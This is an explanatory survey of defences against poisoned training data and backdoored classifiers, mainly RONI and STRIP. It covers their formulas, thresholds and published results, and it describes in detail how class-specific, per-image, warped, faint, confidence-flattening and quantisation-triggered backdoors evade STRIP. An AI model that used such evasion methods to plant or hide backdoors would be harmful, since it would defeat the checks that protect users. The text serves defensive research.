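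People who check the trusted data by hand can miss many poisoned examples. For the META-SIFT study, 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples that had altered inputs and correct-looking labels, according to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026). They did better when the attack changed the labels, but still missed some. A defender can inspect a smaller set more carefully, but a small set gives a noisier estimate of harm. *FR-Train* (2020) tested a related method that uses validation data to guide training, and the method's accuracy dropped sharply when the validation set was only 0.1% the size of the training set.

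Han and colleagues propose SAGE, which compares each training image with a small collection of verified poisoned and verified clean images. Against three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. SAGE avoids RONI's main weakness because it does not depend on validation errors, but someone must first find and confirm a few poisoned examples.

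### Why the order of testing can matter

Without a trusted sample, a RONI-style defence must compare each example with others that may also be poisoned. Each rejection changes the data available for later tests. Suppose two poisoned examples, A and B, are almost identical. If the comparison sets contain B when the defender tests A, adding A makes little difference, so A may pass. If the defender has already rejected B, adding A has a larger effect, so A may fail.

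Suciu and colleagues shuffled the training data so that their results did not depend on a convenient order. Their repeated rounds also give the defender another chance to catch examples that passed earlier. In the 2010 version, order does not matter within a single batch, because accepting or rejecting one candidate does not change the sets used to test the next.

The order could matter again once accepted emails join the trusted pool for the following week. An attacker might begin with mild poison that passes the test and makes the filter's behaviour more erratic. RONI would then measure more variation among the calibration emails and set a looser threshold. In the earlier example of the 2010 rule, raising the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 would raise the allowed loss from 4.5 emails to 6.

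### Honest examples that look harmful

Rare but legitimate examples can fail RONI's test for the same reason as the first emails of a new spam campaign. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise diseases, and the first record of a rare disease closely resembles a common one. Training on this record may cause a few mistakes on patients with the common disease. It may also help the model recognise the next patient with the rare disease, but if the validation set contains no such patient, RONI measures only the mistakes. Missing cases in the validation set also prevent RONI from detecting a focused attack.

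Other filters have made this mistake in practice. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), a filter that removed unusual documents also removed genuine descriptions of rare network attacks, such as worms. In a pilot test on 45 cases, the defence that included this filter did not restore the system's performance at any poisoning rate. A strict threshold can have the same effect in RONI. In *Dancing in the Dark* (2018), where several parties trained a model together, RONI flagged every honest participant once they added strong noise to protect their privacy.

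When poison is rare and hard to detect, even a low false rejection rate can mean that most of the rejected emails are ordinary ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails belong to a focused attack. The 2010 version wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary emails, which would be 297 of the 9,900 here. It caught 7% of attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, which would be seven of the 100. A person reviewing the rejected emails would have to read about 42 ordinary emails for every attack email, and 93 attack emails would still be in the training set.

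## How does STRIP recognise an input that carries a trigger?

A well-made backdoor causes no extra mistakes on clean data, so RONI's test doesn't detect it. STRIP instead relies on an observation by Gao and colleagues that a trigger is useful to an attacker only if it overrides everything else in the image. A defender can therefore test for a trigger without knowing what it looks like, by changing the rest of the image and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

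### What blending does to a prediction

The 2019 paper illustrates the idea with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gao and colleagues stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 training digits, labelled all of them "7", and trained a classifier on these and the clean digits. The classifier correctly identified 98.86% of clean digits, about the same as a classifier without a backdoor, but when digits had the square, it classified 99.86% of them as 7.

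They then took a picture of an 8 and superimposed other digits on it, one at a time. Without the square, the classifier's answer varied from blend to blend, because each picture now mixed two digits. With the square, the answer was 7 every time. They repeated this with 1,000 blends per image, and the answers for the triggered digits never varied.

During training, the classifier learned to predict 7 whenever the square is present, whatever else the picture shows. Blending changes the rest of the picture but leaves enough of the square to activate this rule. A more reliable trigger is more likely to survive blending, so STRIP detects stronger backdoors more easily. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tested this by deliberately weakening a backdoor. Predictions for triggered images stayed steady when the backdoor was strong, but varied about as much as predictions for clean images when it was weak.

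### The algorithm

To test an input x, the defender needs the classifier and a small collection of clean images, which don't have to be labelled:

1. Draw N clean images at random and blend each one with a copy of x.
2. Run the classifier on the N blended copies and record the probabilities it assigns to the classes.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, then average the N entropies.
4. Flag x if the average is at or below a threshold.

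Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over the classes. If there are M classes and the classifier gives class i a probability of y_{n,i} on the n-th copy, the entropy of that prediction, in bits, is

$$H_n=-\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

and the score for the input is

$$H(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n$$

STRIP flags x if H(x) ≤ h, where h is the threshold.

With ten classes, the entropy is highest when every class has a probability of 0.1, which gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one class has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine share the remaining 0.01 evenly, the most likely class contributes 0.014 bits and the others contribute 0.098 in total, so the entropy is about 0.11 bits.

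Suppose a defender makes four blended copies of a clean image and gets entropies of 1.0, 0.11, 1.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.95. If the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on all four copies of a triggered image, the average is 0.11. A threshold of 0.28 separates the two images. STRIP needs more than one copy because a single copy of a clean image can also have an entropy of 0.11, as the second one does here.

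The formula doesn't quite match the paper's description of STRIP. Gao and colleagues describe the method as measuring how much the predicted class varies between copies, but H(x) measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is for each copy. If a classifier assigns ten copies to ten different classes, each with a probability of 0.99, the predicted classes vary as much as possible, yet H(x) is 0.11 and STRIP flags the input. In practice the two measures usually agree, because blending two clean images tends to make a classifier's predictions both inconsistent and uncertain. But a classifier that makes very confident predictions on such blends would cause false alarms.

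### Setting the threshold without any triggered inputs

The defender has no triggered inputs to calibrate with, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. The defender first chooses a false rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that STRIP may wrongly flag, and then sets h so that this share of clean inputs falls below it. Gao and colleagues assumed that the clean scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a false rejection rate of 1%, this gives

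$$h=\mu-2.33\,\sigma$$

In one test on CIFAR-10 photographs, μ was 0.97 and σ was 0.30, so the formula gives 0.27. The paper reports 0.28, presumably because μ and σ are rounded.

The bell curve is least reliable at very low false rejection rates. For the MNIST classifier with the square trigger, a rate of 0.05% would put the threshold below zero, and entropy is never negative. The defender can avoid assuming a bell curve by sorting the scores of, for example, 2,000 clean inputs and using the 20th lowest as the threshold for a rate of 1%. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) sets its threshold this way, as a percentile of the clean scores.

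Each threshold fits only one model, so a defender who retrains the model has to calculate a new threshold. The defender chooses what share of clean inputs STRIP wrongly rejects, but can't use clean inputs to measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that STRIP lets through.

### The 2019 experiments

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On MNIST they used two triggers, the nine-pixel square and a heart the size of the whole image. On the colour images they used one small pattern and one large one. They planted each backdoor themselves, and each worked on at least 99.86% of triggered inputs. For every combination of dataset and trigger, they tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images with N = 100.

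| Data set | Trigger | Average score of clean inputs (bits) | Threshold for 1% false rejection | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Image-sized heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

For the square trigger, the defender would have to accept a false rejection rate of 3% to bring the false acceptance rate down to 0.75%. This contradicts the paper's statement that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept the false acceptance rate below 1%. The paper's headline figure of 0.46% is the average of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

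MNIST is harder because the classifier stays fairly confident about blended clean digits, so the threshold has to be lower. If the classifier assigns the target class a probability of 0.99 on every blended copy of a triggered input, the input's score of 0.11 is well below the CIFAR-10 thresholds but well above those for MNIST. To be flagged on MNIST, the input would need a target-class probability of about 0.998 on every copy.

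With the small pattern on CIFAR-10, no triggered image scored above a hundred-millionth of a bit, while the lowest clean score was 0.029. The gap was far narrower when Gao and colleagues laid a Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole image at 70% transparency, with a highest triggered score of 0.0024 and a lowest clean score of 0.0035. The paper reports no missed triggers and no false alarms for this case, but that requires a threshold inside the gap, and a real defender has no triggered images to show where the gap begins. An ordinary 1% threshold would still have caught all the triggered images, but with some false alarms.

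STRIP did well in several other variations on CIFAR-10:

- With a trigger that was 90% transparent and almost invisible, it missed 0.10% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.
- With ten triggers in one model, each for a different target class, it missed at most 0.1% for any of them at the same false rejection rate.
- With ten triggers that all led to the same class, it missed none.
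- With a much shallower network that classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, it missed 0.6% at a false rejection rate of 1%. Most of the triggered images that slip past STRIP, according to the paper, have also failed to activate the backdoor.

All of these attacks used triggers that work on any image. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on some classes.

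Later results on similar data were weaker. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that STRIP detected 96% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 74% on GTSRB and 63% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The paper promotes a competing method, so its comparison is not neutral. But it attributes some of the misses to faint triggers, which fits the principle that STRIP depends on a strong backdoor.

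### How many copies STRIP needs

A hundred extra predictions for every input would be slow, but Gao and colleagues found that far fewer can work. On the traffic signs, about ten copies were enough to separate every triggered image from every clean one. They suggest choosing N without triggered images by increasing it until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much.

With N = 10, making the blended images took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, so the check took 1.32 times as long. Ten predictions took little longer than one because the graphics processor handled them as a batch. A system that waits for the check before acting has to allow for this delay, which could matter in a car reading road signs. The blended copies don't depend on one another, so more hardware can shorten the delay.

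### Words and sounds

The entropy formula is not specific to images, so STRIP can work on other data if the defender finds a suitable way to disturb it. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio).

For audio, they added another recording to the input. Two texts can't be added together, so they replaced a random 70% of the words in each copy with the words from other clean texts that had the highest TF-IDF scores. A word scores high if it occurs often in one text but rarely in others. Such words carry much of a text's meaning, so inserting them disturbs the prediction more than inserting "the" or "and" would.

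Replacing words can also remove the trigger. In Gao and colleagues' test on film reviews, the trigger was seven words at fixed positions, of which about two survive in an average copy. A one-word trigger disappears from 70% of the copies, so it should be harder to detect. On another data set, they varied the trigger's length from one word to 15 and found that STRIP-ViTA missed fewer inputs carrying the trigger as it grew longer. The one-word trigger was also a weaker attack, working only 70% of the time.

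The film-review model had only two classes, positive and negative, and words from a second positive review do little to change a positive prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore took the replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class. At a false rejection rate of 3%, this cut the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed from 10.3% to 2.05%.

The other text data set consisted of consumer complaints about financial products, in ten categories. They tested two types of neural network on it: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. For audio, they used recordings of spoken digits, with a burst of random noise as the trigger.

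| Data and model | Triggered inputs missed at 3% false rejection | At 1% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on the raw sound | 5.30% | 7.10% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional on an image of the sound | 5.45% | 7.80% |

These error rates are clearly worse than those for images, especially at 1%. The paper's summary figures look better than its full results. For text, it gives an average of 1.1% missed, which matches the average for only the first and third models; the average for all three is 1.9%. For audio, it gives 3.55%, which is the result for the raw-sound model after excluding triggered recordings on which the attack failed. The same figures appear in the peer-reviewed version that Gao and colleagues published in 2022, after tests on more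 than 30 backdoored models.

A few unusual clean inputs can push the threshold too low. When Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in the complaints model, some clean complaints had extremely low scores. A false rejection rate of 0.5% or 1% then set the threshold so low that STRIP-ViTA missed a large share of inputs with certain triggers. Raising the rate to 5% reduced the share missed to below 3% for all ten triggers.

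In the 2019 extension's new image tests, STRIP-ViTA still made no errors when the images for blending came from an unrelated data set, such as traffic signs for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. This helps a defender who has few clean images of the right kind, although calibrating the threshold still requires some. STRIP-ViTA did less well on a traffic-sign model that other researchers had backdoored and published, with a trigger of two by two pixels. That attack worked 97.44% of the time, and STRIP-ViTA missed 7.30% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 3%. This suggests that the perfect scores depended heavily on the attacks working every time.

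STRIP has worked less well on other kinds of data. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) applied it to a malware classifier, mixing each program's list of features with those of 100 clean samples. Against an ordinary backdoor, STRIP missed 97% of triggered samples at a false rejection rate of 3%, and 33.5% at a rate of 15%. *Poisoning the Pixels* adapted STRIP to image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, by combining the pixels' scores into one score for the image. The scores of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that STRIP could hardly separate them.

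### How many alarms are real

As with RONI, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and STRIP misses 1% of those inputs and flags 1% of clean ones. Out of a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 that carry the trigger, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%.

If q is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, and FRR and FAR are the false rejection and false acceptance rates, the share of alarms that are real is

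$$\frac{q\,(1-\text{FAR})}{q\,(1-\text{FAR})+(1-q)\,\text{FRR}}$$

Reducing the false acceptance rate to zero would barely change the result, because there would be 100 real alarms instead of 99. The false rejection rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the alarms were real.

A test on 2,000 clean inputs can't establish a rate that low, because 0.01% of 2,000 is a fifth of one input. Suppose the defender sets the threshold just below the lowest of 2,000 clean scores, so the test shows no false alarms. The next clean input still has about one chance in 2,000 of scoring lower. That would produce roughly 500 false alarms per million inputs, so even if STRIP caught all 100 triggered inputs, only about one alarm in six would be real.

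Gao and colleagues take a flagged input as a sign that the model very likely has a backdoor. At these rates, one flag is weak evidence of that, because a clean model also produces flags. If a system with a 1% threshold suddenly flags 3% of its inputs, the evidence is much stronger, though a change in the ordinary inputs could also cause the increase. The operator also has to decide what happens to a flagged input. A face-recognition system at a door can ask the person to show a pass, so 100 false alarms among 10,000 visitors may be tolerable. A second check is harder to arrange when a car flags a road sign.

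### Screening a stored training set

A defender who has the training data can also train a classifier on the whole suspect set, use it to run STRIP on the stored examples, and then retrain without the flagged ones. *Defenses*, a documentation page for the BackdoorMBTI software toolkit, lists STRIP as a way to produce a cleaned data set for images, text and audio.

For 50,000 images and N = 100, the screening takes five million predictions on top of two full training runs. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, point out that the classifier used for screening can be much smaller than the final model, which keeps the extra cost down. They tested STRIP and other filters against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, choosing for each attack the lowest poisoning rate at which it still worked well. Five of the results for STRIP show how much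 the outcome depends on the attack:

| Attack | Poisoned examples found | Attack success without a defence | After filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a patch, with wrong labels) | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Trojan (a specially designed patch) | 100% | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| CL (clean-label) | 100% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| TaCT (a trigger that works only on some classes) | 51% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
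| Blend (a faint pattern across the whole image) | 14% | 93.5% | 88.5% |

The clean-label attack's correct labels did not protect it from STRIP, which does not use them. STRIP did worse against Blend than it had in 2019, when it caught every image with the Hello Kitty overlay. But the 2019 backdoor worked 99.98% of the time, and the one that Qi and colleagues tested was weaker.

STRIP removed half the poisoned examples in the TaCT attack, but the attack still worked almost as well as before because the remaining half were enough to plant the backdoor again. *ASSET* (2023) therefore judges a filter partly by how often the attack succeeds after retraining. A filter can miss some poisoned examples and still work if too few remain to have an effect.

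False alarms do less harm when STRIP filters training data than when it screens inputs to a live system, where they could lock someone out of a building. Qi and colleagues' version of STRIP discarded about 10% of the clean examples. At that rate, if 500 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and STRIP finds them all, it also discards 4,950 clean ones, so only 9% of the discarded examples are poisoned. Even so, the model trained on the remaining data loses only a little accuracy. When the training set contained no poison, the filter reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 92.8%.

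Screening a training set can fail when it contains very few poisoned examples, because the first classifier may not learn the backdoor well enough for STRIP to detect them. *WPDA* (2024), which introduced an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequency patterns, found that STRIP detected more of the poisoned examples as the poisoning rate rose. At 0.004%, or two images in 50,000, STRIP found none. At 1%, it found all of them on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, but on CIFAR-10 it missed enough for the backdoor to survive.

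## Which backdoors does STRIP miss?

STRIP blends other images into an input and flags the input if the model stays confident. It therefore catches a backdoor only if the trigger works on any image, enough of the trigger survives blending, and the model responds to it with near certainty. The attacker doesn't need any of these properties, because the backdoor only has to work on the unblended image that the attacker presents.

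### Triggers that work on one class

Suppose the black-rimmed glasses fool the face-recognition system only when one dishonest administrator wears them. STRIP blends the administrator's photograph with photographs of other people, and the results no longer look much like the administrator. The glasses are still visible, but the model has learned to respond to them only on that face, so its predictions vary about as much as they would for a clean photograph.

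Gao and colleagues tried a trigger of this kind in 2019. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label images from seven classes as "horse" when the trigger was present, but to still recognise ships and trucks. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the seven classes, 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and triggered images had visibly different distributions of scores, and very low scores were more likely to come from triggered images. But a defender with no triggered examples wouldn't know where to set the threshold, so they concluded that STRIP was not effective against such triggers. This was a fairly easy case for STRIP, because about 70% of the images it blends in come from classes on which the trigger works.

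A trigger that works only on images from one class is harder to detect. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that an attacker can't create one just by taking all the poisoned images from that class. When they added the trigger to 200 traffic signs of one class and mislabelled them, the trained model misclassified 54.6% of triggered signs across all classes. They therefore added "cover" images, which are correctly labelled images of other kinds of sign with the trigger. To fit both groups, the model has to learn that the trigger changes the answer only for one class, the source class. With 2% attack images and 1% cover images in the training set, the trigger worked on 98% of signs from the source class and 4.7% of the others.

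They then measured what share of clean inputs STRIP must flag in order to catch 95% or 99% of the triggered ones:

| Data set | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged, trigger works on all classes | Clean inputs flagged, trigger works on one class | The same, blending only with source-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 95% | 1.8% | 75.4% | 54.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 4.7% | 95.7% | 66.6% |
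| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 95% | 0% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0% | 71.8% | 39.4% |

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to the number of classes. The trigger is most likely to survive when STRIP blends the input with another image of the source class. With 100 blended copies, STRIP would draw about ten such images on CIFAR-10 but only two or three on the traffic signs. The results in the last column assume that the defender already knows the source class, an advantage no real defender has. Even then, STRIP flags more than half of the clean traffic signs, because blending damages the features of both pictures.

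Their own detector, SCAn, tests whether the model's internal representations of the images assigned to each class form one group or two. Two groups suggest that triggered images have joined the real members of the class. SCAn caught 95% of the triggered inputs while flagging only 0.32% of clean traffic signs and 0.47% of clean CIFAR-10 images. However, it needs about 50 triggered inputs to work reliably, so an attacker who needs to get through a door only once could succeed before then. Unlike STRIP, it also needs access to the model's internal representations.

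### Triggers made for a single image

An attacker can go further and make a different trigger for every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second neural network to generate the triggers. During training, they also put each image's trigger on other images and kept the correct labels, so the classifier learned to respond only when the trigger matched the image. On CIFAR-10, matching triggers worked 99.3% of the time. The classifier still labelled 88.2% of images correctly when they carried another image's trigger.

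A backdoor whose trigger works only on the picture it was made for should, in principle, defeat STRIP. Blending changes the picture, so the trigger no longer matches it and the backdoor stays inactive. Nguyen and Tran report that triggered inputs had about the same range of entropies as inputs to a clean model, but they show this only in a plot and give no detection rate.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that STRIP's AUROC against the input-aware attack was 0.962 on CIFAR-10 but 0.528 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

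The CIFAR-10 score is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Tran's account. One possible explanation is that their triggers are harder to disrupt than the matching rule implies. Heavy smoothing reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.7% to 35.2%, yet the attack still worked 99.7% of the time. A trigger that survives so much smoothing may also survive some blending.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes an attack that hides a different, imperceptible trigger in each image. It reports that these images had much higher entropy under STRIP than those of earlier attacks, both on ImageNet and on a collection of faces. In Hou and colleagues' tests, STRIP scored 0.364 against this attack on CIFAR-10 but 0.768 on the ImageNet subset. Whether STRIP detects a trigger therefore depends on the data and the model as well as the type of trigger,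 so a defender can't safely assume that a good result on one data set will hold on another.

### Warps and faint patterns

Some triggers add nothing to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the whole picture, stretching it slightly and unevenly in the same way for every triggered image. The classifier also trains on randomly warped images with correct labels, so it learns to respond to that one warp instead of to any distortion. The attack worked 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. In a test, 40 people who had learned how the attack works misjudged 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for older kinds of trigger.

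A patch in the corner of a picture remains visible after blending, though paler. A warp only bends the picture's own lines and edges, and blending lays a second, unwarped picture over them. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies of warped and clean images then covered similar ranges. Hou and colleagues report similar results, with an AUROC of 0.469 on CIFAR-10 and 0.563 on the ImageNet subset. Although blending disrupts the backdoor, it survives the disturbances that an attacker is likely to meet in practice. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still worked on 96%.

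Another version of the warping attack has no single target class, and its warp makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one on the list. In tests, this worked on 93.4% of CIFAR-10 images. When STRIP blends a triggered image with other images, each blended copy may look like any class, and the backdoor shifts the prediction to the class after that one. The predictions therefore vary even when the warp survives the blending.

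STRIP can miss faint patterns that cover the whole image because blending makes them fainter. If a pattern makes up 20% of each pixel and STRIP blends the image equally with a clean one, the pattern makes up only 10% of the result and has to compete with detail from the second image. STRIP did separate images with the image-sized Hello Kitty overlay from clean ones in 2019, so the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) is too strict when it suggests that STRIP works if the trigger is in a corner or at least doesn't overlap much with the main content. But later tests of overlays went badly. Hou and colleagues, for example, measured an AUROC of 0.453 for one on CIFAR-10.

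*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that STRIP detected triggers far less often when they were blended patterns, physical objects or Instagram-style photo filters. Even against a patch, STRIP did worse than in the original experiments. At a false rejection rate of 10%, it caught 81.7% of triggered inputs when the attacker had poisoned the training data, and 89.3% when the attacker had edited a small part of the finished model.

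### Backdoors that leave the model unsure

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the model to be less certain about triggered images once they are blended with others. Gao and colleagues tested this by blending each of 600 poisoned CIFAR-10 images with ten clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training set. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended images, but STRIP gave triggered images scores similar to those of clean images.

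They replied that the defender can detect the tampering from the scores of clean inputs alone. The random labels had made the model uncertain about all blended images. Every clean score was above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, while the average for an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger was 1.11. The scores also no longer followed a bell curve. Gao and colleagues saw the same effect on traffic signs.

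This check works against that attack, but the attacker doesn't need to make the predictions random. Suppose the model assigns the target class a probability of 0.85 on every blended copy and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. The entropy is then about 1.09 bits, close to the average for clean CIFAR-10 images in the 2019 tests and far above the thresholds of 0.28 and 0.38. The model still predicts the target class every time, but STRIP misses the backdoor because its score doesn't measure whether the predictions agree. If the training doesn't affect clean images, their scores look normal and the check finds nothing. A defender could also count how often the most likely class changes, which would expose this backdoor, but an attacker who knew about the count could train against it too.

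*HaS-Nets* (2020) describes STRIP as naturally vulnerable to its "ε-Attack" because STRIP relies on a statistical regularity in how backdoored models behave. The attack worked more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 once ε, a setting the attacker chooses, exceeded 0.3.

Correctly labelled cover images can also make a model less confident in the target class when it sees the trigger. In Tang and colleagues' attack, these images limit the trigger's effect to one class, but an attacker can also take them from every class. If a training set has 100 triggered images with the target label and 100 with their correct labels, the trigger by itself predicts the target class only half the time. The model may therefore be uncertain when blending obscures the rest of the image. If it gives the target class a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among nine other classes, the entropy is about 2.6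 bits.

Qi and colleagues built an attack on this principle in 2023. To compensate for the weaker association, they made the trigger stronger after training than it was in the poisoned images. The attacker only needs to control some of the training data, not the training procedure. But the input-aware attack and WaNet require an attacker who trains the model, and STRIP's designers also assumed this kind of attacker.

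An attacker can also try to evade STRIP by weakening the backdoor so that it succeeds less often. Gao and colleagues argued that this gives up the main advantage of the attack. The weakened backdoors in *Low-ASR Backdoors* did evade STRIP, and whether their lower success rate matters depends on how often the attacker can try. If a trigger works on 30% of photographs, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker might be able to upload ten photographs to a content filter without attracting the attention that ten failed attempts at a guarded door would.

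The backdoor may also be inactive when the defender runs the test. Developers often quantise a model, storing its parameters with fewer digits, before putting it on a phone or other small device. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that only this conversion activates. Before quantisation, the trigger had no effect, so STRIP couldn't distinguish triggered from clean inputs. Afterwards, triggered inputs had the low entropy that STRIP detects. A defender therefore needs to run STRIP on the version of the model that will be used.

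### Clean inputs that look triggered

A model's prediction for a clean image can also stay the same after blending. If a bold stop sign fills the frame, the model may still classify the image as a stop sign after STRIP mixes in a dim photograph of a different sign. STRIP does not distinguish stability caused by a trigger from stability caused by strong ordinary evidence in the picture.

When Gao and colleagues used a trigger with 80% transparency on CIFAR-10, the lowest clean score was 0.004 and the highest triggered score was 0.017. At least one clean image was therefore more stable than a triggered one, so no threshold could have separated the two groups completely. The overlap was larger at 90% transparency, where the lowest clean score was 0.065 and the highest triggered score was 0.62. Most clean and triggered scores were still far apart.

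The false rejection rate is an average over all clean inputs, and the errors may not be evenly distributed. If an office has 1,000 staff and STRIP flags 1% of clean photographs, it could flag a different ten people each day, or it might flag the same ten every day because their faces are unusually distinctive. Someone who tests the system only on a mixed collection of photographs wouldn't notice the difference.

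If the model is confident about clean blends, as the handwritten-digit classifier was, the threshold has to be so low that triggered inputs get past it more easily. An attacker who trains the model could deliberately teach it to be confident about clean blends.

The defender would then see low clean scores but might not recognise them as a warning. In the 2019 tests, clean inputs averaged between 0.19 and 1.11 bits, depending on the data set and trigger. A score of 3 bits on ten classes is obviously strange, but a score of 0.2 could mean either that someone has tampered with the model or that the images are easy to classify. A customer who bought the only copy has no clean model to compare it with.

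### Tests that don't mix in other images

Like STRIP, three later detectors disturb something and check whether the prediction changes, but they don't blend the input with another image. A trigger made for one class or one image therefore stays with the content it depends on.

SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies every pixel value by increasingly large factors and checks how often the predicted class stays the same. A triggered image tends to keep its class at more of these factors than a clean one does. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted class, so it works even if the model doesn't output probabilities.

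SCALE-UP's weakness is that pixel values can't exceed 255, so multiplying them can erase a trigger. Suppose the trigger is a white square on a grey background with pixel values of 128. Doubling the values turns the background white as well, and the square disappears. Hou and colleagues point out that the limit also causes false alarms, because a clean image made up of pure black and white doesn't change. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean images from ordinary classes and 54% to 94% of clean images from the target class.

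TeCo, also from 2023, corrupts an image in several ways, such as adding noise or blur, and increases the severity of each until the model's prediction changes. The prediction for a clean image tends to change at about the same severity for each kind of corruption, while the prediction for a triggered image may persist under one kind and change quickly under another. TeCo flags inputs for which these severities are uneven.

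Hou and colleagues' IBD-PSC leaves the image alone and changes the model. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network using learned parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Starting from the last such layer, multiply the learned parameters by 1.5 in more and more layers, until the model misclassifies over 60% of a small set of clean images.
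2. Make five altered models, each with one more scaled layer than the one before.
3. Run the input through the original model and note the predicted class, y′.
4. Average the probabilities that the five altered models assign to y′, and flag the input if the average exceeds 0.9.

If k is the number of scaled layers in the first altered model and F̂_i is the model with i scaled layers, the score is

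$$\text{PSC}(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=k}^{k+4}\hat F_i(x)_{y'}$$

Suppose the five altered models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to a clean image's original class. The average is 0.48, so the image passes. For a triggered image, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. They average 0.97, so the detector flags the image. Unlike STRIP, which treats low scores as suspicious, this detector looks for high ones.

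Hou and colleagues compared the four detectors, using the published code and default settings for the older three. The table gives AUROC scores on CIFAR-10, with a second column for STRIP on the ImageNet subset:

| Attack and trigger | STRIP | STRIP, ImageNet subset | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blend (a pattern over the whole image) | 0.453 | 0.799 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
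| PhysicalBA (a patch made to survive physical changes) | 0.884 | 0.618 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each image) | 0.962 | 0.528 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| WaNet (a slight warp) | 0.469 | 0.563 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 0.364 | 0.768 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| BATT (a spatial transformation) | 0.449 | 0.554 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

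STRIP performed worse than guessing against four of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Against one of them it scored 0.364, which means the triggered image usually looked less suspicious than the clean one. STRIP came last overall, with an average of 0.64 across the seven attacks, compared with 0.87 for TeCo and SCALE-UP and 0.99 for IBD-PSC. The paper prints an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP, but this doesn't match SCALE-UP's individual results. For the ImageNet subset, the paper gives STRIP and SCALE-UP identical results against WaNet on two measures, so one of those figures may also be a copying error.

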